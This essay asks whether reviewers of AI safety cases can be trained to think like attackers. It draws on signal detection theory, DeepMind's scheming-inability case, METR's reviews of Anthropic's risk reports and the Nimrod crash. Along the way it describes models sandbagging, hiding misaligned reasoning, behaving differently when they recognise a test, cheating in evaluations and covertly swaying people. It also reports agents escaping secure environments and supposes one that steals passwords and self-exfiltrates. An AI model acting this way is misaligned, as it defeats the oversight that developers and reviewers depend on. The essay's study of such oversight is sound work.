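# Can a security mindset be taught to people who review AI safety cases?

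## What reviewers of AI safety cases are asked to do, and how to tell whether training helps

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*), and other industries, from car making to health care, later adopted them. Since 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety policies. Someone other than the author must judge whether the argument holds. Many people want these reviewers to think like attackers and to know how far to trust their own judgment. Most of the evidence on whether training can produce either ability comes from other fields, including intelligence analysis,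 forecasting and financial auditing.

### The parts of a safety case

*How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, divides a safety case into three parts: a precise claim about what "safe" means, evidence, and an argument linking the two. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists a fourth part, the scope, which is the set of conditions under which the claim holds, such as who can use the model and how long the case stays valid. The claim has to be about outcomes, so a list of the tests a developer ran is not a safety case unless the developer explains why the results make the risk acceptable. The reviewer should presume the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise.

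Suppose a company wants to sell access to a coding model called Heron. The top-level claim of its safety case is that for the next twelve months, with access only through the company's servers, Heron will not enable an unskilled person to shut down a hospital's network. The company argues that such an attack has five stages, that an unskilled person would need the model to carry out all five, that Heron cannot do two of them, and that nobody will get much more ability out of it within the year. As evidence, the company offers 200 simulated attacks in which Heron never completed either of those two stages, a report from hired attackers who spent three weeks trying to get more out of it, and a forecast of how much Heron will improve with better software tools.

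A reviewer looks for defeaters, which are specific doubts that, if true, would undermine a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference. For example, Heron may have underperformed on purpose, or the simulated networks may be harder to break into than a real hospital's. If the hired attackers worked on the same simulations, the two main pieces of evidence could share a fault. Real lists of defeaters contain similar doubts. In a worked case for an AI system, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) records that two claims depend on the same evaluation method, and that nobody has derived the 1-in-10,000 target in the top-level claim. It also warns that an open defeater does not prove that the case will fail.

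### Who reviews, and for what decision

Usually, the developer writes the case, a reviewer examines it, and a decision-maker uses the result to decide whether to train, release or license the system. The reviewer may be a separate team inside the company, an outside auditor or a regulator, and a regulator sometimes makes the decision as well. Google's framework, as summarised by the Future of Life Institute (2025), includes review of a safety case before deployment. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) goes further and argues that outside auditors should get deep, secure access to non-public information and verify developers' claims about safety and security.

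Buhl, Sett and colleagues ask reviewers to judge whether the assumptions in the scope are reasonable and, where the developer chose its own safety objective, whether that objective is suitable. They also ask reviewers to check whether the lower-level claims, if all true, would establish the top-level claim, to weigh how strongly the evidence supports each claim, and to repeat some of the tests themselves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) advises reviewers to identify the weakest parts of a safety case before they see which parts the developer considers weakest.

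It is not obvious that safety cases make systems safer. Buhl, Sett and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that they work, though practitioners mostly think well of them, and that errors and confirmation bias can creep in without a capable reviewer. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI researchers have adopted the term but left out much of the method. In older industries, work on the case begins with the design and continues until the system is retired, whereas AI versions mostly argue, at release, that testers found nothing wrong. Safety engineers call a case that merely confirms a decision "paper safety". As Buhl, Hilton and colleagues wrote, nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model, so a reviewer can expect to find gaps in every case and will have the harder task of judging which ones matter.

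### The security mindset

Good engineers think about how to make things work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2008), in *Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional*, described the security mindset as thinking about "how things can be made to fail". His best-known example is a toy ant farm that came with no ants, only a card on which the buyer wrote an address so that the company could post some. A friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier was more interested in the fact that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote down. He had a similar thought about SmartWater, a liquid that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership: he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police. (Whether this habit is a single trait, and whether anyone can teach it, is a separate matter that comes up later.)

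Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, divided the mindset in two in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI alignment. "Ordinary paranoia" consists of imagining attacks and blocking each one. A programmer with this habit who fears that somebody will steal the file of user passwords hides the file, then encrypts it, then hides the key. But the system can still reconstruct every password, and an intruder clever enough to find the file can probably find the key as well. The deeper skill is to remove the assumption that nobody will read the file. The standard way is to store only a one-way hash of each password. The computer can check a login against this scrambled version but cannot turn it back into the password, so a thief who reads the file cannot log in with what it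 contains.

Yudkowsky argues that security rests on a story about why the system is safe, and that the story should need as few assumptions as possible. Summarizing this in *Security Mindset*, abramdemski adds that each remaining assumption should be very certain and that the conclusion should be a guarantee worth having. This nearly describes a good safety case. With Heron, an ordinary paranoid would think up more ways the model might fake weakness and ask for a test against each. Somebody with the deeper skill would ask whether the company could release Heron in a form that stays safe even if the model did fake its results, for instance by keeping it away from the tools the two hard stages require.

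The dialogue also contains an exercise that reviewers could use. The student writes down the assumptions behind a belief that a system is secure, and keeps rewriting them until they no longer mention success or failure. "Nobody can guess the password" becomes "every password has at least 50 bits of entropy" (about 10<sup>15</sup> equally likely possibilities) and "no attacker can make more than a trillion tries". A reviewer can check both statements, and can calculate from them that the chance of guessing a given password is at most a little under one in a thousand. Yudkowsky had no data on whether the exercise trains anybody, and the character who proposes it admits to "wildly guessing".

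### Anticipating threats and judging how likely they are

Whether training helps reviewers notice problems and whether it helps them judge how serious those problems are are separate questions, as one of Schneier's examples shows. A student on a university security course collected a car from a dealership's service department by giving only a last name, and wrote a blog post about how a thief could do the same. Schneier had doubts about the analysis, since he did not know who would be liable or what insurance would cover, but he thought these were details and that the important thing was to have noticed. That may be right for a student, but a reviewer also has to say whether the problem is serious enough to stop a release.

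Threat anticipation is naming, before the event, the ways in which harm could come about. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A reviewer might think of thirty ingenious attacks on Heron and call each one 90% likely to work, when only two would. Another might know from long experience that about three in ten such cases contain a serious flaw, say "30%" each time, and be well calibrated without ever naming a flaw. Anticipation needs imagination and knowledge of the system, while calibration needs a sense of how often similar judgments have turned out wrong, which people can hardly acquire without feedback.

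Reviewers of AI safety cases rarely learn whether their judgments were right. Checking an estimate of a 1-in-10,000 risk against experience would require tens of thousands of comparable systems. Trainers can, however, score reviewers on practice cases whose faults are already known, or on predictions that can soon be checked, such as whether a second laboratory will reproduce a test result.

### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

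Suppose three reviewers each read the same 100 practice cases, 30 of which contain a serious flaw. For each case, they state the probability that it is flawed. Ada says 30% every time. Bram says 60% for 40 of the cases, 24 of which are flawed, and 10% for the other 60, 6 of which are flawed. Chen divides the cases into the same two groups as Bram but says 95% for the 40 and 1% for the other 60.

| Reviewer | Calibrated? | Separates flawed from sound? | Brier score |
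|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | Yes: 30% stated, 30% flawed | No | 0.21 |
| Bram | Yes: 60% and 10% stated, 60% and 10% flawed | Yes | 0.15 |
| Chen | No: 95% and 1% stated, 60% and 10% flawed | Yes, exactly as well as Bram | 0.20 |

Discrimination is the ability to tell sound cases from flawed ones. Ada has none. Bram and Chen discriminate equally well, because their high pile holds 24 of the 30 flawed cases (80%) and only 16 of the 70 sound ones (23%).

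The Brier score is the mean squared gap between a reviewer's stated probability that a case is flawed and the truth, counted as 1 if the case is flawed and 0 if it is sound. Lower is better. A stated probability of 90% gives a squared gap of 0.1² = 0.01 if the case is flawed and 0.9² = 0.81 if it is sound. The score combines calibration and discrimination, so it is a useful summary but doesn't show which of the two a reviewer lacks. Chen, who is good at telling flawed cases from sound ones but far too sure, scores hardly better than Ada, whose probabilities don't distinguish them at all. They need different training, since Chen has to practice stating probabilities and Ada has to learn what a flaw looks like.

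### More perceptive, or only more suspicious

Many reviews end in a verdict of pass or fail instead of a probability, which makes it easy to mistake a greater willingness to reject cases for a gain in skill. Suppose that before a course, reviewers catch 60% of flawed cases and wrongly reject 20% of sound ones, and that afterwards they catch 80% of flawed cases but wrongly reject 40% of sound ones. If the organisers report only the increase in flawed cases caught, the course looks like a success.

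Signal detection theory, which psychologists first used to study how people pick out faint sounds and images, supplies a way to separate the two effects. As Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain it, the judge forms an impression of each item and answers "yes" when the impression is strong enough to pass some threshold. For a reviewer the impression is how flawed the case seems. A correct "yes" is a hit and a mistaken one is a false alarm. A lower threshold raises both rates at once, and the only way to get more hits together with fewer false alarms is to form impressions that separate the two kinds of case better. The index d′ ("d prime") measures that separation:

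d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

Here z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(60%) is 0.253 and z(80%) is 0.842. Proportions below 50% mirror those above it with a minus sign, so z(40%) is −0.253.

- Before the course: z(60%) − z(20%) = 0.253 − (−0.842) = 1.095
- After the course: z(80%) − z(40%) = 0.842 − (−0.253) = 1.095

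So d′ stays at about 1.10, and the reviewers have become more suspicious without getting better at telling flawed cases from sound ones. Their threshold, measured by c (minus half the sum of the two z values), moves from +0.29, a leaning towards passing cases, to −0.29, an equal leaning towards rejecting them. If hits had risen to 80% while false alarms stayed at 20%, d′ would have risen to 1.68.

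A decision-maker may still want reviewers to be more suspicious. If 10 cases in every 100 are flawed, the change catches 2 more of them and rejects 18 more of the sound ones, which is worthwhile if a missed flaw is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm, as it may well be when the risks are catastrophic. But a manager can probably get that result without a course, by telling reviewers to be stricter. Stanislaw and Todorov cite research on juries in which the judge's definition of reasonable doubt altered how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told the guilty from the innocent. Training in attack thinking seems especially likely to make reviewers stricter without making them better at telling flawed cases from sound ones, because anyone who learns to find doubts will find some in sound cases too.

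Misinformation researchers have had the same dispute about *Bad News* and *Go Viral!*, online games meant to teach players the tricks behind fake news. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five earlier studies. It found that, where the true and fake items were comparable, players became more likely to call any news false but no better at telling true from fake. *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) pooled 33 experiments on games and videos, with 37,025 participants, and found better discrimination with no general rise in suspicion. The larger analysis deserves more weight, so the games probably do teach something. Settling the question required counting the true stories that participants called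 false as well as the fake ones they caught.

Hazard training can improve people's ability to tell hazards from non-hazards. In *Game-based situation awareness training for child and adult cyclists*, children practised spotting hazards in a game. Their hit rate rose from 74% to 82%, their false alarm rate fell from 41% to 32%, and their average d′, a measure of this ability, rose from 0.88 to 1.43.

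The index is independent of the threshold only if the impressions from flawed and from sound cases both follow bell curves of equal width. An analyst cannot check this from pass-or-fail verdicts, but can if reviewers state a probability for each case. The analyst can then compare hits and false alarms at every possible threshold, and calculate calibration and the Brier score from the same answers. Threat anticipation needs separate scoring, for example by counting how many seeded flaws (defects the organisers planted) a reviewer names.

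### What it means for training to work

People who say that a course "works" may mean any of five things, each harder to show than the one before:

1. Participants like it. They rate it highly or say that they feel more able.
2. They follow the steps. After a course on defeaters, their reports contain lists of defeaters.
3. They judge better on the task they practised, with higher discrimination, better calibration or more of the real threats named.
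4. The skill transfers to tasks unlike those in the course, such as a new kind of safety case about a new kind of model.
5. The gain lasts for months, through ordinary work and without the trainer in the room.

Success at one level is weak evidence of success at the next. Reviewers can enjoy a course and learn nothing from it, or fill in every box of a template and still approve the same bad cases. The child cyclists improved within the game they were practising, which is a third-level result and doesn't show how they would ride in traffic. Each experiment in the sections that follow is evidence only for the levels it measured. The fourth level matters a great deal for AI reviewers, because the models and the arguments for their safety change faster than anyone can rewrite a course.

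## Published reviews of AI developers' safety arguments

Six reviewers led by Stephen Barrett published their criticism of a Google DeepMind safety case in April 2026. The closest comparable work that they knew of was by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models and has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Both sets of reviews show what capable people notice in a real safety argument and how they reach a verdict. The reviews were not designed to test training, so they provide only limited evidence about its effects.

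### DeepMind's argument about Gemini 2.5 Pro

Scheming is the covert pursuit of aims that the developer did not intend. In 2025 Mary Phuong and colleagues at DeepMind argued that their model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not do severe harm by scheming. Proving that a model's aims are good is very hard, so they argued that it lacked the ability, whatever its aims. The argument has two branches:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth equal to that of the most skilled humans and at least basic situational awareness, meaning knowledge of what it is and where it is running, and the ability to use that knowledge.
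- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.

If both statements are true, the conclusion follows. DeepMind supported the stealth requirement by comparing the model with an employee. It argued that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their companies, so a model under similar oversight would have to be as skilled as they are. It supported the second statement with tests, using five tasks as proxies for stealth (in one, the model had to do something subversive and then cover it up) and eleven for situational awareness. DeepMind claimed that Gemini did worse than people on the stealth tasks and failed the situational awareness tasks.

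The second branch requires "at least one" weakness, so the developer needs to show only one. The safety argument therefore depends heavily on the first branch. If a model could do severe harm with stealth alone, proving that it lacked situational awareness would not show that it was safe. The reviewers recommended that DeepMind argue that the model has both weaknesses.

### How the reviewers worked

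*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* describes a review by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. Between them they knew safety engineering, AI governance, machine learning and model evaluation, though some had never worked on a safety case. DeepMind clarified its top-level claim before they began and could comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers followed Assurance 2.0, a method under which a case is complete only when no credible doubt remains that could change its conclusion. They credit the method with revealing important concerns. Robin Bloomfield, who devised Assurance 2.0 with John Rushby, co-wrote the paper, so this endorsement is not independent.

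The members spent a week studying the method. Each then read DeepMind's paper alone and wrote down their doubts, so that they wouldn't influence each other's first impressions.

The reviewers then tried to establish the scope of the case and found many problems. In the main diagram, DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", but in the text it argued mostly about harm through scheming. DeepMind had not defined severe harm, so the reviewers had to set their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment within DeepMind or across Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They also could not tell whether DeepMind had used the case in deciding to release Gemini. DeepMind expected the case to cover the model's immediate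 successors within four months, but the case relied on the model lacking certain abilities. Some of these, such as planning and awareness of context, also make a model useful, and DeepMind was working hard to improve them.

DeepMind had not described the system around the model, so the reviewers drew their own version. It has eleven components, including the people who set tasks and approve results, the software that assembles prompts and stores memories, the access controls, the monitors, and the gateway to outside tools. Of the eleven, DeepMind tested only the language model. But a stored memory can give a model information about its situation that it could never have worked out, and a series of steps can hide a purpose when each step looks harmless. A deployed system may therefore be stealthier and more aware of its situation than the model alone.

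The next step was to work out how harm could come about. The team brainstormed and then developed four routes:

- A misaligned model quietly weakens safety software that it helps to write, and a more capable successor exploits the gap.
- Staff hand over more and more work to AI until nobody understands the system well enough to notice a fault.
- A misaligned model does the harm itself.
- An employee makes a mistake that gives a model far too much access.

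In one example of the last route, a safety researcher sets up a test environment with a privileged account and unrestricted internet access, and the AI agent inside finds passwords, sends them out and establishes itself elsewhere. The reviewers judged that stealth and situational awareness would help the agent but that it needs neither. This route would still be open even if all of DeepMind's test results were correct.

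The team then went through the argument line by line, looking for defeaters. Two members each took a branch and afterwards criticised each other's work. Their published list contains 20 defeaters, and they note that DeepMind had already raised ten of them, such as the possibility that an AI acts too fast for human overseers. DeepMind could evidently think of doubts about its own case, but in the reviewers' view it had not resolved them or explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

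### CrowdStrike, Knight Capital and the comparison with employees

Much of the first branch depended on the claim that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind's diagram listed "threat modelling and examples" as support, but the reviewers found only a short analogy in the paper. They looked for counterexamples and found two clear ones. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost the UK alone an estimated $2 billion or more. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. In both cases, one bad change got past the ordinary controls without anyone having to hide anything.

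CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' own billion-dollar threshold. A defender of the case could reply that both events were accidents, which reveal little about how often oversight catches a saboteur. That partly answers the reviewers, but DeepMind worded its claim to cover severe harm of any kind, so an accident can still count against it. A saboteur who could push out the CrowdStrike update would also need to stay hidden only until the update was installed.

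### How much the tests proved

Two of the reviewers weighed the tests using confirmation theory, which measures support for a claim by how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. They graded the support for each claim in words, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They declined to publish numbers because the probabilities would have been too subjective and the tests overlapped too much.

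In nine of DeepMind's eleven tests of situational awareness, the model had to notice that it could not finish a task without changing a configuration file, so the reviewers put the number of truly different tests at about three. If a model without situational awareness is twice as likely to fail each test as a model that has it, eleven independent failures would multiply the odds that the model lacks it by 2<sup>11</sup>, or 2,048, while three would multiply them by only 8. The reviewers thought that only two of the five stealth tests gave real support.

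The two members concluded that the results moderately confirm the narrow claim that Gemini does not reliably show stealth or awareness on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirm that it lacks the stealth or awareness that would matter once it is deployed. Gemini could have failed the tasks because it lacked persistence or skill with tools, or the surrounding software could make up for what the model lacks. The two members found the exercise valuable because it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, though they wrote that its outputs were "not directly useful".

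Finally, the team wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. A counter-case does not have to show that harm will occur. The first is against relying on tests. DeepMind had conceded that Gemini might underperform on purpose but had done nothing to rule it out, and a test of behaviour cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and chooses not to act on it. The reviewers added that developers of safety-critical systems typically have to demonstrate failure probabilities of around one in a billion, and that no known method can do this through black-box testing. The second counter-case concerns human oversight. In one of DeepMind's own experiments, models swayed people's decisions between 35% and 56% of the time without detection. The third is that product tests must be supported by evidence about the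 organisation behind the product, for example that it controls changes well enough for results on the tested version to apply to the version in use.

Barrett's team judged the case by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be harsher than DeepMind intended if the paper was only research. They praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. They also said that with closer contact they could have quickly rejected it on grounds they found very early, and could have asked for the missing documents before spending more time.

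### What the first reading caught

An appendix to the review, relevant to training, compares the notes members made when first reading the case alone with the concerns the team later developed through structured work. The pooled notes already contained many of those concerns, and every member could see that the case was incomplete. How much a member spotted was "clearly correlated" with experience of AI, evaluations and safety assurance.

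The comparison also revealed a few significant doubts that the structured work never developed. DeepMind examined whether Gemini was able to scheme but not whether it was inclined to. DeepMind also treated the ability as all or nothing, when a model might have some of it. It overlooked that a model needs no stealth where nobody is monitoring it effectively. It presented the case as an argument about inability but relied on human oversight, which belongs to a different type of argument based on control. The team wrote that it might have developed these doubts further with more time.

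This is only weak evidence that a week of study is enough, that experience matters most, or that elaborate procedures add little to a careful reading.

All six members studied the method before they read DeepMind's paper, so it is unknown what they would have noticed without it. A careful newcomer would probably have asked what "severe harm" meant. It is harder to guess whether they would also have questioned the "at least one" in the second branch. There was no comparison group that read the paper without the week of study, which could have answered this.

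The link with experience is based on six people, and the paper doesn't give counts for each of them. People with more experience of AI evaluations also know more about the subject, and may be more confident about writing down an objection. Their advantage could come from a general habit of looking for weaknesses, which a course might teach in a week, or from years of seeing many evaluations go wrong, which a course could hardly replace.

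The same people did the free reading and then the structured review, when they had their own notes to build on and far more time. Crediting the structured procedure with what they added would require a comparison with a second team that spent four person-months on the same case without it. The procedure may even have caused the reviewers to drop the doubts, if dividing the work into separate streams drew attention away from points that belonged to none of them, though lack of time explains the omissions equally well.

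The deeper difficulty is that nobody knows which of the 20 defeaters would prove decisive or what all six people missed. The reviewers set out, on principle, to show that the system was not safe to deploy, because they regard this as a powerful way to counter the authors' confirmation bias. Such a team would find doubts even in a sound case, and they did not review one for comparison. Without a hit rate or a false alarm rate, it is unclear whether the experienced members were more discerning or merely readier to object.

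The paper proposes a workshop for teams new to the work. An expert explains the method, and the team practises on a small safety case that others have already reviewed, then compares results. This would give reviewers some feedback, but it would measure their agreement with the earlier team, and both teams could miss the same flaw.

### METR's first review of Anthropic

Unlike Barrett, METR had access to the developer's files for its reviews. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that the company's deployed models posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent one by METR.

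For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared the unredacted report, a draft of the internal review, sample data from its tests of the model's behaviour and some of the evidence behind an earlier decision about the model's capabilities. METR also sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist", a list of assumptions its verdict would depend on, and asked it to confirm or deny each one. One was that developers had never penalised the model for writing about deception or other misbehaviour in its chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. Another was that nobody had seen the model underperform on purpose. The checklist resembles the exercise in Yudkowsky's dialogue.

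The checklist led Anthropic to revise parts of its report. Anthropic first replied that training had put negligible pressure on the chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. This matters because a model that training punishes for writing down bad intentions may learn to leave them out, which makes their absence from its written reasoning less reassuring. METR had also wanted to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers, to check for misrepresentation. It managed to speak to only one, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

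METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought three parts of the argument were weak enough to create real uncertainty. First, Claude Opus 4, the main model under review, might be able to conceal simple misaligned reasoning by never putting it into words. Second, it might recognise tests and change its behaviour, which would undermine Anthropic's assessment of its alignment. Third, Anthropic had not explained how it knew that sabotaging safety research or poisoning training data would be too complex for the model. The published review lists 3 significant and 9 minor issues, compared with 6 and 17 in an earlier draft. Anthropic had dealt with many of the 23 issues in the draft by revising its report or answering questions, and some of the 12 in the published review were new.

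### The March 2026 review and the staff survey

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed the next report, which covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR again read an unredacted version and a draft of the internal review, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions. METR received the report on 11 February and sent back a first draft of its review two weeks later. It agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it graded the four main supporting claims less favourably.

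| Anthropic's claim | METR on the reasoning | METR on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Current training methods are relatively unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals | Significant issues | Mostly agrees |
| The alignment assessment found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6 | Sufficient | Agrees |
| Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the assessment | Significant issues | Uncertain |
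| Limits on hidden reasoning and long-term planning make ambitious harm very difficult under existing safeguards | Significant issues | Agrees |

The second claim means little without the third, because a search that finds no problems is reassuring only if it would have found any that existed. METR expected Opus 4.6 to recognise that many test scenarios were artificial, and Anthropic had not analysed in depth how this affected the model's behaviour. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. In its own measurements, METR had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated, compared with 5 for the previous model, though it had not looked for cheating in exactly the same way for both models.

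If Opus 4.6 might be able to hide its goals, much of the case for its safety depends on whether it is too limited to do serious damage. METR objected to Anthropic's evidence that it is, which came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. At first, three of them thought that with three months of improvements to the surrounding software, the model could likely replace an entry-level researcher, and two thought it already could. All five changed their minds after Anthropic followed up with them, which brought the final count to zero. METR worried that the follow-up had pressured them, though it was unsure how much. If Anthropic went back only to the people who had said yes, the follow-up could lower the count but never raise it. METR did not think so small a survey would reliably catch an emerging capability, and recommended tests that could set an upper limit on what the model can do.

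METR admitted that it would have been less confident in its conclusion without knowing that Opus 4.6 had been in public use for weeks with no major incident or dramatic new display of capability. This is a candid and reasonable use of evidence, but someone reviewing a case before release won't have it. A clean record is also weak evidence against rare disasters, as the crash of a British Nimrod military aircraft shows. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that later in 2026, agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic got out of supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies.

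Anthropic revised its report after seeing METR's draft review, and METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. METR still advises readers to consult its review of the original version. Reviews of original versions are also better for measuring what reviewers find, because final reports no longer contain the weaknesses that reviewers persuaded developers to fix.

### Agreeing with a conclusion that the evidence does not support

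METR (2026) went further in a May 2026 review of the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report that deals with automated research. It found that the report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. The staff survey was again a large part of the problem. METR criticised its sample size, question wording and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

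METR accepted the report's conclusion because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own evaluations and the lack of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field. It would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. In its updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR kept its verdict that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim.

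METR thus answered separately whether the system is safe enough and whether the argument shows that it is. Reviewers can easily confuse these two questions. A reviewer who already believes that a model is harmless may be tempted to accept a poor argument, and one who has just refuted an argument may be tempted to think the model dangerous. Trainers would want to score the two answers separately.

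A few of the reviews' findings do not depend on METR's judgment. Anthropic confirmed that training pressure on the chain of thought might not have been negligible. Its own documents show that five of the 16 employees changed their answers, and the missing response can be confirmed by counting. In each case the reviewers compared a summary with the underlying facts, or asked the company to do so. That takes persistence and access more than an attacker's imagination, and much of a reviewer's usefulness may come from such ordinary work. However, these successes are a selected sample, because METR's reports cannot include errors it failed to notice.

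### Reviews since the summer of 2026

METR has since carried out its own pilot assessment of the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, going beyond commenting on documents that developers write. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers the period from 16 February to 16 March rather than a single model. It focuses on rogue deployments, in which agents operate outside their developer's control. METR stated that, except where noted in the report, the companies' redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

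Anthropic published another risk report in August 2026. It runs to 186 pages and raises the company's rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" (*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026, a commentary for security specialists). METR reviewed two parts of it, with very different levels of access. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report, and they described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

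In the meantime, Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to an employee's, to close the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company understands. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on wider access of this kind. The reviewers agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but they thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is a sharper disagreement than any in the earlier reviews, because it concerns a threshold Anthropic set for itself.

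Outsiders can check little of the reasoning behind the review. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which accompanied the review, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that there were redactions. It added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Wider access probably makes reviewers better informed, but here it left readers more dependent on trusting them. Some readers do not trust METR. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and argues that an accountant in that position would have to step aside.

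METR raised doubts about test recognition in October 2025 and again in March, and they remained unresolved in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports Anthropic's figures for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model's internal states suggested that it took the situation for a test and that this influenced a concrete choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5 had been 32%. Anthropic now measures how often this happens, but cheema found little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour, which a reviewer would need to know how far to discount the results.

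These reviews don't show whether the reviewers are well calibrated. Barrett's team chose verbal grades over numbers, and in October 2025 and March 2026 METR stated its verdicts in phrases such as "very low but not negligible". Nobody can calculate a Brier score from such phrases, and two reviewers could agree on the words while one meant a chance of 1 in 100 and the other 1 in 100,000. In 2025 METR urged Anthropic to make more predictions about how its models would perform, so that the company could calibrate its expectations and notice surprises. Reviewers could also make predictions to calibrate their own judgments.

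## The Nimrod safety case: a review that missed a fatal hazard

Reviewers of DeepMind's and Anthropic's arguments wrote before any disaster, so nobody knows which of their doubts mattered most. Investigators of the Nimrod, a British military reconnaissance aircraft, could work backwards from a known failure. Work on the Nimrod's safety case ended in March 2005. Eighteen months later, a fire destroyed one of the aircraft, XV230, and killed all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to examine the wider causes, and in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) he concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the crash.

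### A fire that needed nothing to break

On 2 September 2006, XV230 refuelled in mid-air and turned towards its operational area over Afghanistan. According to the timeline in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew reported fire and smoke warnings eleven minutes after refuelling. They last made radio contact five minutes later, and soon afterwards a Harrier pilot flying above reported that the Nimrod had exploded.

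Haddon-Cave thought that fuel had most probably overflowed through a valve during refuelling, run back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into a compartment called the No. 7 tank dry bay. There it would have touched the cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried air at about 400 degrees. He thought a leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source. The *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, from the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator that the government created after the crash, notes that quite possibly no part of the aircraft failed. The valve and the duct both worked as designed. The manufacturers had fitted the duct in about 1969, an extra cooling pack fed by it in about 1979, and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. A reviewer who checked the reliability of each part could have missed the danger, which came from having fuel so close to a hot pipe.

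### Who wrote the case and who accepted it

BAE Systems, the manufacturer, wrote the first two phases of the safety case. The Ministry of Defence's Nimrod project team accepted that work and wrote the third phase itself. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review reprinted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*.

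The people who flew and repaired the Nimrods had no part in the safety case. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that very few people at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's home base, knew it existed. They would have had trouble consulting it, since only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site, gave full access.

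### Hazard H73

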